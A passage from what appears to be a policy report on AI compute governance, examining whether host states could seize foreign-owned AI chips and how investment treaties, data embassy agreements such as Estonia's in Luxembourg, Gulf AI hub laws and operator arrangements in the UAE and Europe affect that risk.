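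A company has to read an agreement's text to find out whether it can bring a claim, because a database listing can mislead. UNCTAD's *United States of America*, the list of American agreements in its investment treaty database, includes a supply chain pact with India, Malaysia and 11 other countries that came into force in February 2024. The database files the pact under treaties with investment provisions, a broad category that includes agreements to cooperate or hold talks.

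In the Gulf, American investors are more likely to rely on contracts. *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (Hajjaji, 2025) advises them to pay close attention to arbitration clauses and waivers of state immunity. It notes that many choose to arbitrate in the financial free zones of Abu Dhabi or Dubai, which have their own English-style courts. However, a contract binds only those who signed it, so if the local partner is a private developer, the owner may have no contractual claim against a government that seizes its property.

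The other option is to own the investment through a company in a third country that does have a treaty with the host. Columbia Capital, a venture capital firm in Virginia, had put its money into Devas through a company registered in Mauritius, and so it could use the Mauritian treaty. Such a company must exist before a dispute becomes foreseeable, because a tribunal may treat a later restructuring as an abuse. Some treaties also let the host deny protection to a company that does no real business in its place of registration. (The same structure could confuse ownership-based counting, since the legal owner of American chips might be a Mauritian company.)

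The table applies the test to American money in India.

| Question | Columbia Capital in Devas | A US-owned data center in India now |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a treaty with the home state? | It did not use one | Apparently not |
| Is there one through a third country? | Yes, through Mauritius | India has since ended that treaty and most of its older ones, so the owner would need one still in force |
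| Who holds the investment? | A Mauritian company with shares in Devas | Whichever company owns the chips, which may not own the building |
| What does the security exception require? | A link to essential security | Depends on the treaty |
| How would the owner enforce an award? | Under the New York Convention, against claims of immunity | Probably the same way |

Political-risk insurance can fill some of the gaps. Private insurers and multilateral bodies sell cover against expropriation, political violence, breach of contract and restrictions on moving money abroad. The owner may be paid long before any tribunal rules, and the insurer generally takes over the claim against the state, but the chips stay where they are. Policies also have exclusions, and insurers can dispute a large loss for a long time, as they did in the London litigation over aircraft in Russia.

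### How long claims take and how often states pay

Four disputes that Quinn Emanuel cites give a sense of the time and money involved. The start years come from the case numbers.

| Dispute | Started | Award or settlement | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windstream v. Canada, over offshore wind | 2013 | September 2016 | CAD 25.2 million |
| Infrastructure Services v. Spain, over renewable energy | 2013 | June 2018 | €101 million |
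| E.ON v. Spain, over renewable energy | 2015 | January 2024 | €300 million |
| Vattenfall v. Germany, over nuclear power | 2012 | March 2021 | €1.425 billion in a settlement, after a claim for €4.3 billion |

That is a range of roughly three to nine years, not counting any fight over enforcement. Four cases picked by a law firm are a poor sample, but five years seems a fair working figure. All four investors won an award or a settlement, but across all finished cases, states have won somewhat more often than investors, and many cases settle.

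None of these sums comes near the cost of a large AI cluster. Some awards have been larger. In 2014 a tribunal ordered Russia to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion, which Russia has refused to pay.

Most states do pay the awards against them. Quinn Emanuel cites an ICSID study of 253 awards up to the end of 2021, which found that about 90% of damages awards with a known outcome ended in voluntary payment or a settlement. That figure probably overstates compliance somewhat, because a settlement may be for less than the full amount and some outcomes are unknown. The firm also cites a 2023 report by N. Lavranos on the most frequently sued states, which found that their unpaid awards had almost doubled within a year. Spain's rose from eight to 15, with at least $1.3 billion outstanding. The report ranked Venezuela, Spain, Russia and Ukraine as the least compliant.

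When a state resists, the delay can outlast several generations of chips. Argentina took over private airlines from Spanish investors in 2008, and the dispute was still before the D.C. Circuit, a US appeals court, in July 2026 (*Titan Consortium 1 LLC v Argentine Republic*, 2026). Russian and Crimean forces seized Ukrainian companies' facilities in Crimea in 2014, and the owners' claims were before the same court in February 2026 (*Stabil Llc et al v Russian Federation*, 2026).

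### A $10 billion seizure

Suppose that a host seizes a foreign-owned cluster in December 2026. It cost $10 billion and has 200,000 chips (both figures are invented). The owner has a good treaty, files at once and wins the full market value at the end of 2031, with 5% annual interest:

$10 billion × 1.05^5 ≈ $12.8 billion.

By the day of the award, the host has had five years of computing. If 3% to 9% of the chips fail each year, between about 125,000 and 172,000 of the original 200,000 still work, and the host has already used the equivalent of all 200,000 running for four years or more.

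The host would not expect to pay the full amount, though. If it values future payments at the same 5% rate, a certain award of $12.8 billion in 2031 costs it $10 billion in today's money. If the owner has an even chance of winning, and the host expects to pay 90% of what it loses, the expected cost is

$10 billion × 0.5 × 0.9 = $4.5 billion.

| The owner's position | Expected cost to the host, in today's money |
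|---|---|
| Certain to win and collect in full | $10 billion |
| Even chance of winning, 90% payment | $4.5 billion |
| The same, with 60% excused as in the Devas award | $1.8 billion |
| No treaty, or a complete security defense | Nothing under a treaty |

Even a host in the first row has only bought $10 billion of chips at the market price, on five years' credit. That would be a poor reason to start a dispute if it could order the same chips from Nvidia. But a government under an export ban can't buy them at any price, so compulsory purchase on credit is a good deal for it.

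A tribunal could not repair the damage by ordering the host to return the chips in 2031. If the world's AI compute doubles every year, the cluster's share of it will have fallen by a factor of 32 by then. Any money awarded would go to the owner. The other parties to an AI limit had counted on the host staying within it, but they have no claim under the investment treaty.

### Whether the bill deters governments

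Defenders of the treaties would say that this calculation leaves out most of what a state could lose by not paying. It risks the seizure of its commercial property abroad, a worse credit rating and the loss of future investment. These risks are the usual explanation for why so many states do pay, and a finance ministry can estimate the losses before a seizure. Treaties also give a cautious official a specific figure to show a minister. A small country facing a liability of $10 billion might well decide against a seizure.

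The cases give this view some support. Vattenfall's claim ended with a payment of more than €1.4 billion, so even a powerful government had to take the treaty seriously. In the Mauritian case, the investors quoted the head of India's space agency as saying that he wanted to end the contract without much embarrassment or financial loss to the government. If the quotation is accurate, he was considering the possible cost.

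Germany closed the nuclear plants and India cancelled the contract even though both treaties were in place. The compensation they expected to pay seems to have influenced how these governments acted more than whether they acted.

Neither side can settle the matter by counting cases, because when a treaty deters a government from seizing property, there is no dispute to count. Economists have mostly studied whether signing investment treaties brings in more foreign investment. Some have found a clear increase and others little or none. Even a firm answer would be only weak evidence about seizures, since companies may invest for other reasons, or may value a treaty mainly as protection against tax changes and withdrawn permits.

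The threat of a treaty claim, like the threat to stop supplying chips, is weakest against a host already under broad sanctions, because other governments have frozen its foreign assets and its lenders have left.

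## What data embassies protect

In a data embassy agreement, the host state promises not to enter the premises or take what is inside, even with compensation. This is stricter than an investment treaty, which lets the host take the chips and dispute the compensation for years. If a host made and kept this promise for a large AI cluster, the seizure argument would fail for that cluster. So far, governments have made the promise mainly for copies of state records.

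### Why Estonia wanted its registers abroad

Estonia does much of its government business without paper. In 2007, cyberattacks took down 58 Estonian websites at once, including those of the government, most newspapers and several banks, according to Luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. The country lost no data, but it began to plan for a worse attack. When a land register exists only as a database, destroying the servers destroys the proof of who owns which land. With a copy abroad, the state could restore its records after an attack. It could even keep working in exile if another country occupied its territory, as Nighat (2026) notes in *Data embassies*, a critical essay on the idea.

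Estonia and Luxembourg started their data embassy project in 2015 and signed a treaty on June 20, 2017. Since 2018, a high-security data center in Luxembourg has held an extension of the Estonian government's cloud. e-Estonia, the country's official showcase for digital government, says the site can run the most critical services as well as store backups. A Luxembourg parliamentary committee expected the site to have no link to the internet, which would make an online attack unlikely. Running services there would require some connection, presumably a private line or one that Estonia opens in an emergency.

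Estonia feared attacks on its own territory, so it put its data embassy in a host state it trusted. The seizure argument concerns the opposite risk, that the host state could seize AI chips owned by a foreign party.

### The 2017 agreement

The treaty, *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, has ten articles and runs to four pages. Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés, published it with the government's commentary and the committee's report in *Projet de loi 7185* (2023).

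Under Articles 1 and 2, Luxembourg supplies a dedicated space in a data center "in full working condition", and Estonia pays rent for it. Estonia owns the equipment, and Luxembourg must give Estonia's authorized representative access to the space.

The central protection is in Article 3, which makes the premises inviolable and "exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution". (Courts use attachment and execution to seize property over a debt or a judgment.) No Luxembourg official, including the police and the military, may enter without the representative's approval. The article presumes approval in a fire or other emergency that needs immediate protective measures and could endanger safety.

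Article 4 requires Luxembourg to protect the site against intrusion and damage as well as it protects its own sites. The government's commentary adds that the building will meet NATO standards for physical security.

Articles 5 and 6 cover the site's contents and communications. Estonia's equipment and software licences are immune from "every form of legal process". The data count as Estonian state archives, which Luxembourg may not search or requisition. Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor them. If communications fail for reasons beyond either side's control, Luxembourg must give the site the same priority as an embassy.

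Under Article 7, Estonia may not use the premises for anything incompatible with the agreement's purpose. If the two governments cannot settle a dispute, Article 8 sends it to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. Each side has two months to appoint one. If the panel is still incomplete after three months, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint the missing arbitrators.

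Under Article 10 of the agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg, either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg could not keep the equipment and archives by doing so, because it must hand them to Estonia's representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify a representative, it must protect them like its own archives until a legal one appears. It would therefore have to keep them safe even if Estonia had no functioning government, which is the case Estonia feared most.

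The name "data embassy" is slightly misleading, because the site is not legally an embassy and nobody who works there receives immunity. According to the Chambre des Députés file, the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which governs embassies, inspired the agreement but does not apply to it. The agreement has no clause making the site the sovereign territory of the country that owns the data, although Luxembourg's official website describes such data centers that way. Ordinary embassies also stand on the host's territory, but the host has agreed not to enter them.

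A data embassy may have less legal protection than a real one. The Vienna Convention forbids the host's agents to enter an embassy without the consent of the head of mission, even in a fire. Estonia's emergency clause is closer to the rule for consulates, which is in a separate 1963 convention. A state that has suffered a breach of international law may respond by suspending some of its own obligations, but under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, it may not suspend the inviolability of diplomatic or consular premises. A data center that is neither an embassy nor a consulate may not benefit from that exception, so in a bitter dispute the host could argue that the other state's conduct entitled it to suspend its promise.

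The text also leaves a small gap in its protection of hardware. It expressly protects the premises and archives from requisition, but it protects the equipment only from "legal process", and an army that seizes the servers may not be using any legal process. This gap matters little for a state archive, because the government interprets the clause as covering seizure in its commentary, and nobody can reach Estonia's servers without entering the protected premises. A treaty about AI chips should close the gap, because the host would want the hardware itself.

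### Later versions

Monaco followed in July 2021. Its territory covers about two square kilometers, so it has no room for a second data center at a safe distance from the first. Luxembourg now hosts a full copy of Monaco's government cloud in the town of Bissen. *Projet de loi 7957* (2023) shows that Jean Asselborn, then foreign minister, put the agreement to parliament in January 2022. The agreement is meant to guarantee the security and inviolability of Monaco's premises and data, according to the summary in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2025). The arrangement follows the Estonian model and also protects a state's own records.

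Bahrain instead uses a domestic law on cloud services for foreign parties, *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Ministry of Legal Affairs, 2018). Under Article 3, data that foreign customers store in Bahraini data centers fall under the law of the customer's home country, as the law firm Al Tamimi explains in *Diplomatic immunity for data*. A Swiss company's files in Bahrain can thus stay under Swiss law. The law goes well beyond Luxembourg's agreements by covering private companies, but it does not stop the Bahraini government from seizing the machine that holds the files.

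Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. The finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, had announced in Davos that January that the government was working on the idea, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. The draft describes three classes of hub, meaning a data center or a clearly separated part of one. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* sets out the differences:

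- A private hub is for a foreign government's exclusive use. It could receive immunities for its "staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack", on terms that the two governments would negotiate.
- An extended hub lets a foreign operator host data and services under foreign law. The operator's government must sign an agreement with Saudi Arabia and guarantee that the operator follows the rules.
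- A virtual hub lets a service provider place its customers' content under the law and courts of the customer's own country.

Private hubs would go further than the Estonian agreement by protecting staff. But the Saudi Council of Ministers could cancel any hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest country ended. A government that wanted the chips in a crisis would probably have at least one of those grounds. By contrast, the Vienna Convention obliges a host to respect an embassy's premises, property and archives even after relations have broken off.

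Lawyers disagree about how long protection would last after a cancellation under the draft. Pinsent Masons says 120 days for every kind of hub, or longer if the notice provides for it. Al Tamimi (2025) applies the 120 days to virtual hubs and says the agreement between the two governments would set the period for private and extended hubs. Al Tamimi's reading seems more likely, since it goes through the relevant article for each type of hub separately.

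The main promoter of digital embassies in the United Arab Emirates is a company, the Abu Dhabi AI group G42. In January 2026, it was trying to persuade foreign governments to host data in such embassies on its infrastructure, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). Computer Weekly describes a framework called Greenshield, which G42 wants to combine with agreements between governments. A company's promises to its customers cannot bind the police or the army, so until the UAE signs such an agreement, a digital embassy there is essentially a hosting contract.

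Interest in data embassies is growing. India is exploring an arrangement with the UAE, and Singapore has considered one in India. The research firm Gartner expects at least 15% of nations in volatile regions to have formal data embassy agreements by 2029, up from a few countries today (Davison 2026, *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat ‘digital bullseye’ risk*).

As of December 2026, the two data embassies in Luxembourg are operating and Bahrain's law is in force. The Saudi law is apparently still a draft. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists it as not enacted, and Nighat called it a draft on August 27, 2026. No arrangement in force is known to protect the hardware of a privately owned AI cluster.

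### Five tests

Supporters use "data embassy" and "digital embassy" for all of these schemes, although some protect a room full of machines and others only the legal status of files. The schemes also differ in whose property they protect, whether they cover hardware as well as data, whether the host may enter in an emergency, how fast the host can end the arrangement, and who enforces its terms.

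| Test | Estonia in Luxembourg | Bahrain's cloud law | Saudi private hub (draft) | Saudi extended and virtual hubs (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose property? | The Estonian state's | Foreign customers' | A foreign government's | Foreign operators' and customers' |
| Hardware too? | Yes | No, only data | Yes, if the two governments agree | The draft promises foreign law for data and services, not immunity for machines |
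| Emergency entry? | Yes, for fire and similar dangers | The rule on data does not keep officials out | Depends on the agreement | No bar on entry; for virtual hubs, Saudi Arabia may also act against content it considers harmful |
| How fast can the host end it? | 24 months | As fast as it can change its own law | By cabinet order, with protection for as long as the agreement provides | The same for extended hubs; about 120 days for virtual ones |
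| Who enforces it? | Arbitrators, if either state asks | Bahrain's courts and officials | Depends on the agreement | Foreign courts for the content, Saudi authorities for the site |

The UAE has no column because the answers would depend on agreements that governments have not yet signed. A column for Monaco would probably look much like Estonia's.

In the table, the arrangements that protect hardware are for governments, and the ones open to companies mostly protect data, which is a problem for the owner of a commercial cluster. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes a trade-off between strength and speed. A treaty like Estonia's gives strong protection but takes a long time to negotiate, while a host can introduce a domestic law like Bahrain's sooner.

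The Forum proposes a common framework that would extend future data embassies from storage to computing. One recommendation, which bears directly on priority orders, is for time-limited protections so that a surge in the host's own demand does not displace the guest. The framework's exit rules would make data and workloads portable, but a company's chips cannot be copied to another country overnight as a government's files can. Contributors to the framework include executives from G42 and Amazon Web Services, part of the industry that would sell these services.

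### A commercial cluster on Estonia's terms

If the United States and Norway signed the Estonian agreement with only the names changed, it would not at first protect the American company with 100,000 H100-equivalents in Norway. The agreement covers equipment that the guest state owns and has installed on premises provided by the host state, but these chips belong to a private firm and are in a private building.

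The US government could bring the chips under the treaty's protection by buying or leasing them, which would make it a large commercial cloud owner in Norway. Alternatively, the two governments could extend the treaty to cover a named company's equipment. This is simpler but raises the question of why Norway should give a foreign business the privileges of a foreign state.

If AI chips in a data embassy in Norway were immune from every form of legal process, neither a bank that had lent money against them nor an unpaid electricity supplier could have them seized through a Norwegian court. Norwegian police could not search the building, and safety inspectors could not enter without permission. Estonia's servers raise few such problems because they hold a government's own records and do no business with the public. For a commercial site, Norway would surely ask for exceptions covering debts,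 crime and workplace safety, and each exception would give its officials a lawful reason to enter.

If the ownership problem were solved, the main gain would be that Norway could no longer lawfully requisition the cluster, even for its army or at a generous price. The Estonian agreement lacks the essential-security exception that gives host states their best defense under many investment treaties. Norway might still plead necessity under general international law, but the conditions are strict.

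Under the emergency clause, a fire crew could enter to put out a fire, but it could not start running Norwegian software on the machines. The clause would need more care for emergencies that involve the computing itself. If someone were using the cluster to attack the Norwegian power grid, the government could say that lives were in danger and that it needed immediate protective measures. The clause would then arguably let it enter to stop the attack. Its soldiers would already be inside at that point, although the clause would not let the government keep the chips afterwards.

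Notice is where Estonia's terms differ most from the Saudi draft. At eight chips to a server, the cluster has 12,500 servers. An owner with 24 months to leave would have to move

12,500 ÷ 730 ≈ 17 servers a day,

which is slow but manageable. In 120 days it would have to move about 104 a day, and find somewhere to put them. (The 120 days in the Saudi draft are for moving data and services, so the owner of the machines might not have even that right.) A long notice period also makes the chips less attractive to wait for, since they fall much further behind newer ones in 24 months than in 120 days.

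Electricity would remain a weak point. A cluster of this size draws about 150 megawatts, roughly a fifth of Luxembourg's average use. Norway could switch it off from a substation without entering the site. That would break the promise to keep the site in full working condition, but the Estonian text guarantees priority in a crisis only for communications, not for power. Like other threats to the power supply, cutting the power would hurt the owner without giving Norway any computing.

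The agreement also would not stop Norway from giving orders to Norwegians. Estonia's terms grant no immunity to individuals, so local technicians would have to obey Norwegian law even while working in a room that Norwegian police could not enter. How much this matters depends on who runs the site day to day.

If Norway broke the agreement, the company could not sue under it. Only the US government could demand arbitration, and Norway could delay the choice of arbitrators for three months before an outsider chose them. The Estonian text has no procedure for an urgent order in the meantime. An investment treaty is better for the owner when it comes to enforcement. A careful owner would want both treaties, which could apply to the same site.

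### What the promise is worth

States usually respect inviolability, which is the strongest reason to take it seriously. Thousands of embassies are within easy reach of the host's police, and many contain things the host would like to see. Governments stay out largely because they have embassies of their own, and breaking into one would put their own diplomats at risk everywhere.

Inviolability also limits what officials may do under the host's own law. Luxembourg's parliament approved the Estonian agreement by 58 votes to 2, and the country's courts rank treaties above ordinary statutes. A minister who ordered a requisition would therefore break domestic as well as international law, and a judge or civil servant could refuse to cooperate. Without the treaty, an emergency statute that allowed requisition with compensation would leave them no legal ground to object. This protection depends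 on independent courts and is slight where the ruler can simply issue a new decree.

A host state can still break its promise to protect an embassy, as the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran showed. On November 4, 1979, militants overran the embassy and took its staff hostage. The Iranian government had not ordered the attack, but it failed to protect the building, and about two weeks later Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation. The United States took the case to the International Court of Justice, which ordered Iran on December 15 to return the premises and free the hostages. Iran ignored the order. In its judgment of May 24, 1980, the Court held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy and for later adopting the militants' actions as its own. It ordered Iran to return the premises, property and archives and to make reparation.

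The Court also rejected the idea that Iran's grievances against the United States could excuse the seizure. The judges reasoned that a host that suspects an embassy of abuse can expel the diplomats or break off relations, so it has no need to storm the building. The United States won a strongly favorable ruling but did not get its embassy back, and the hostages stayed in captivity for another eight months. Iran released them on January 20, 1981, under a deal that freed Iranian money the US government had frozen.

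An interim order in under six weeks is about as fast as international courts work, and far faster than anything in the Estonian treaty, but it had no effect on a government that had decided to accept the consequences. Elected governments, as well as revolutionary ones, have violated embassies. In April 2024, Ecuadorian police forced their way into the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice president. Ecuador's elected government has its own embassies to protect, but it seems to have judged that the arrest was worth the consequences.

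Luxembourg's clean record with data embassies is weak evidence that host states would leave AI chips alone. Luxembourg has little use for encrypted copies of Estonian registers, so it has had no temptation to seize them, whereas a working AI cluster is useful to any government that can run it. Estonia also keeps the originals at home, so it would lose only a spare copy if Luxembourg broke its promise. The owner of a seized cluster would lose the cluster itself.

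Host states would also have less incentive to reciprocate than they do with embassies. Nearly every country has embassies abroad, but few host states have large AI clusters there. Norway would have no cluster in the United States for Washington to seize in return, so the main deterrent would again be the threat to stop chip deliveries.

Nighat describes data embassies as a bet that "legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control". In her account, the protection depends on the treaty, the host's stability and the private companies that supply the technology, and it fails if any one of them fails. The Estonian site uses equipment and services from foreign companies. Her criticism is strongest against schemes like Bahrain's, where the guest gets little beyond a choice of law. It is somewhat too harsh on the Luxembourg model, which explicitly forbids entry and seizure and gives the guest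 two years to leave.

A host state's promises don't bind its enemies, either. Bahrain had the most developed data embassy law in the Gulf when Iranian drones hit Amazon's facilities there in 2026. The data may well have remained under foreign law even as the servers went offline.

### Whether immunity should change the count

If a host granted strong immunity to a foreign-owned cluster in a published treaty, the case for not counting the chips toward the host's limit would mainly be about incentives. If 100,000 American chips count toward Norway's limit whatever Norway promises, it has no reason to give up its power to seize them. It may even turn the data center away to save room for its own chips. If immunity removed the chips from its total, Norway would have a good reason to grant it, and each such promise would make a seizure a little less likely.

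Other countries could verify only part of this bargain. They could read the treaty and check that the host's parliament had approved it. If the guest state agreed, inspectors could also count the chips and confirm that the guest still controlled them. Some of the tools for this may already exist. The UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* describes a G42 system that lets American partners continuously and verifiably monitor US-origin AI chips in the UAE. G42 built it to reassure the United States, but a similar system could report to an international agency.

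Such monitoring can show that the host has kept its promise so far, but not that it will keep it next month. If immunity meant that the American chips didn't count toward Norway's total, Norway could triple its usable compute on the day it broke the treaty, provided it could solve the practical problems of running seized machines. The monitors would notice at once, but by then it would be too late for the other parties to prevent the breakout.

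Exempting everything inside a data embassy from the host's count would also create a loophole, because in the newer schemes the host often owns the hardware. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that Nvidia would supply 18,000 advanced chips to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, a state body, as the first step toward several hundred thousand. If Saudi Arabia rented those chips to foreign governments in a "hub", the exemption would lower its count even though it still owned the chips and the guests owned only the data. G42's digital embassies in the UAE would raise the same problem.

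Inviolability can also hinder inspection. The Estonian agreement bars Luxembourg's officials from the premises, so Luxembourg cannot vouch for what runs there. An agreement on AI chips would need the guest state itself to admit inspectors, because violations would otherwise be easiest to hide in the most protected data centers.

Immunity alone is too weak a reason to stop counting chips toward the host state's compute. It lowers the chance of a seizure, perhaps a good deal in a country with independent courts, but the host can still physically seize the chips. The seizure argument is about what a state can quickly command, and a treaty that the state can break within hours does little to change that. Immunity is a better reason to count the chips toward the home state's compute as well, because it strengthens that state's control over them.

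Existing data embassies hold state records and probably few AI chips or none, so an agreement could leave them out of the count at almost no risk. Inspectors could check that this remained true by reading the power meter from outside, because a server room full of archives uses a small fraction of the power of a large AI cluster.

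## Agreements on who operates the data center

Existing data embassies protect rooms of state records, but most foreign-owned AI chips are in commercial buildings without such immunity. Negotiations over these chips have mainly been about who runs them. Companies and officials call many of the resulting agreements "sovereign", but they use the word for two nearly opposite arrangements.

American companies are to operate data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and the US government has attached conditions to the chips. These terms keep the foreign sites under home-state control. European customers want American cloud technology run by Europeans under European law, so that an order from Washington can't cut them off. This arrangement would move control toward the host state.

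The label therefore reveals little about what a host would gain by taking over a site. Seven questions about the agreement reveal more:

1. Legal owner: which company has title to the chips, as distinct from the building?
2. Local entity: is there a company under the host's law that the host could put under forced administration, and what does it own?
3. Staff: where do the people with access live, and what passports do they hold?
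4. Administrator credentials: who can log in and assign work to the machines, and does the login still work if someone cuts the link abroad?
5. Encryption keys: who can read the stored data and models?
6. Update channel: who writes the software and firmware updates, and who decides whether to install them?
7. Shutdown: who can order the site to stop, and who would carry out the order?

Administrator credentials matter more here than encryption keys, which sales material tends to emphasize. A hospital that holds its own keys can stop a cloud company or a government from reading patient files, but the keys don't control the chips. Whoever has the administrator credentials can delete the encrypted files and use the machines for other work.

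### Who controls the Gulf campuses

The largest test is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster on a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. According to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the Emirati company G42 will build it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reports that G42 also pays for the buildings. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser, so he would also be one of the people discussing a seizure.

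OpenAI and Oracle presumably hold the administrator credentials, since they need them to operate the cluster. The UAE controls the land, the power supply and the police. It is less clear who owns the chips, because G42, OpenAI and Oracle all have US permission to receive them. Any chips that G42 both owns and runs are already held by an Emirati company, so the government would not need to seize them from a foreign one.

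Less is public about Saudi Arabia's agreements. In November 2025, Business Recorder reported that Humain, a government-backed AI company, and Elon Musk's xAI planned to develop data centers together, including one of 500 megawatts. Joint development could involve almost any of the arrangements on the checklist. If Humain's engineers run the site, Saudi Arabia could redirect the chips by ordering the company to do so, but if xAI's engineers run it from abroad, the government might struggle to use the chips even after sending in troops.

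The US government had a chance to settle such points through export licenses. On November 19, 2025, it allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, would monitor compliance. In January 2026, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute was still urging the department to publish the requirements. According to Just Security, export licenses limited China's remote access to data centers in the UAE. It is unknown whether the licenses also covered staff, credentials or disputes with the host, so other countries could not have relied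 on them in a treaty.

### What changed in July 2026

The licenses soon mattered much less. Just Security describes a US rule of July 2026 as lifting the restrictions on AI chip exports to the UAE, but the text is narrower. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the license requirement for the country and exempts a list of recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the defense ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
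- G42 and its affiliate Core42
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Anyone else in the UAE must still get a license or apply to join the list. But for the companies building the big sites, the practical effect is close to what Just Security describes, which is that the security conditions on earlier shipments no longer apply.

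The exemption for the armed forces weakens the seizure argument in one respect, because a government whose army can order advanced chips directly has less reason to take someone else's. It also strengthens the argument, because the rule covers transfers inside the UAE and requires no license when every end user is on the list. If the UAE army took over Oracle's chips, it would apparently already be an approved user of them. The US government could still object on other grounds, but it could not easily claim that it had never approved the recipient.

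The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027. To keep them, both must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply again. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. On July 15, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors.

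The rule does not define a US company. G42 could register in Delaware, move its headquarters to Texas or sell 51% of its shares to American funds, and each step would satisfy a different test of nationality. If the 51% were spread across many funds, the Al Nahyan family might still control the company with 49%. This complicates ownership-based counting. Suppose G42 owns 200,000 H100-equivalents in Abu Dhabi (an invented figure). When the investors signed, all 200,000 would move from the UAE's total to the US total, even though the same engineers would still run the same machines, protected by the same guards.

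A real change of ownership would still let the US government subpoena the directors, block a sale and prosecute executives who defied it. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) tied the approvals to Emirati investment in American data centers, and Just Security finds no new security commitments from the UAE. The administration seems to have bargained harder over investment than over who would control the chips in a crisis.

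If G42 has not become an American company by April 6 and the US government refuses a new approval, G42 would lose its easiest way to get new chips but keep the ones it has. That is when a host has the most to gain from seizing more chips. The risk of seizure would be smaller than under a full embargo, because government agencies could still buy chips.

### European clouds under local control

European buyers mostly worry about the operator's home state. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off service to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored service within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. European customers could easily imagine the US government ordering a similar cutoff.

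In January 2026, Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg, separate from its other cloud regions. Amazon owns it through German companies. EU residents run it, and Amazon plans to move to a staff of EU citizens. Amazon designed the system to keep working if it loses its connection to the rest of the world, and authorized European employees can use a copy of the source code to maintain it.

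Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud runs in its ordinary European data centers, where staff who live in Europe approve and monitor remote access by engineers elsewhere. Its Sovereign Private Cloud runs Microsoft software on machines at the customer's own site. Customers of either can keep their own encryption keys, but Microsoft is still subject to American courts in both cases. In June 2025 a French senator asked the legal director of Microsoft France whether he could guarantee that French data would never go to the US government without French consent, and he replied under oath that he could not.

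Two French ventures go further by putting French companies in charge of running cloud software written by Microsoft and Google. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which sells Microsoft's services, and Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology. Both ventures follow the rules for SecNumCloud, a label from the French cybersecurity agency. S3NS received the label in December 2025. The rules limit any single shareholder from outside the EU to 24% of a provider and all such shareholders together to 39%.

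| Question | Stargate UAE | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Bleu and S3NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal owner of the chips | Unclear | Amazon's group | Apparently the French ventures |
| Local entity | G42, which builds the site | German subsidiaries | French companies under French control |
| Staff | Unknown, though the operators are American | EU residents | The ventures' own staff |
| Administrator credentials | Presumably OpenAI and Oracle | Staff in the EU | The French ventures |
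| Encryption keys | Unknown | Customers can hold their own | Customers can hold their own |
| Updates | American suppliers | Amazon, with a copy of the code in Europe | Google or Microsoft writes them, the venture installs them |
| Shutdown | The operators, or the UAE by cutting the power | The German managers, under pressure from Amazon | The French managers |

These European services mainly provide ordinary cloud computing to ministries, hospitals and banks, and probably hold a small part of Europe's AI chips. But a government could ask for the same terms at a large AI cluster.

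If Germany decided to take over a cluster built on Amazon's European terms, the staff would already be in the EU, with the source code and logins that work without a connection to Seattle. The government could put Amazon's German subsidiary under a trustee, as it did with the German subsidiaries of Gazprom and Rosneft in 2022, and tell the staff to keep working, all without sending soldiers. If another Amazon company owned the servers, Germany could requisition them separately.

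The features that protect Europe from an American shutdown also remove most of the practical obstacles to a European seizure, because a system that can run without its owner can keep running when the owner objects. That was not their purpose, and a customer's wish for local staff does not imply a plan to take the chips. Germany would still depend on American companies for replacement chips and firmware, and eventually for new versions of the software, but that would hardly matter in a six-month crisis.

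The chips apparently already belong to a French company, so no takeover would be needed. Counting by location and counting by ownership would both assign them to France.

### The best case for counting by ownership

Supporters of ownership-based counting argue that a limit meant to control what people do with AI chips should apply to those who direct their use. In normal operation, at most American-owned sites abroad, an American company decides which model trains on a cluster, which customers get capacity and which jobs wait.

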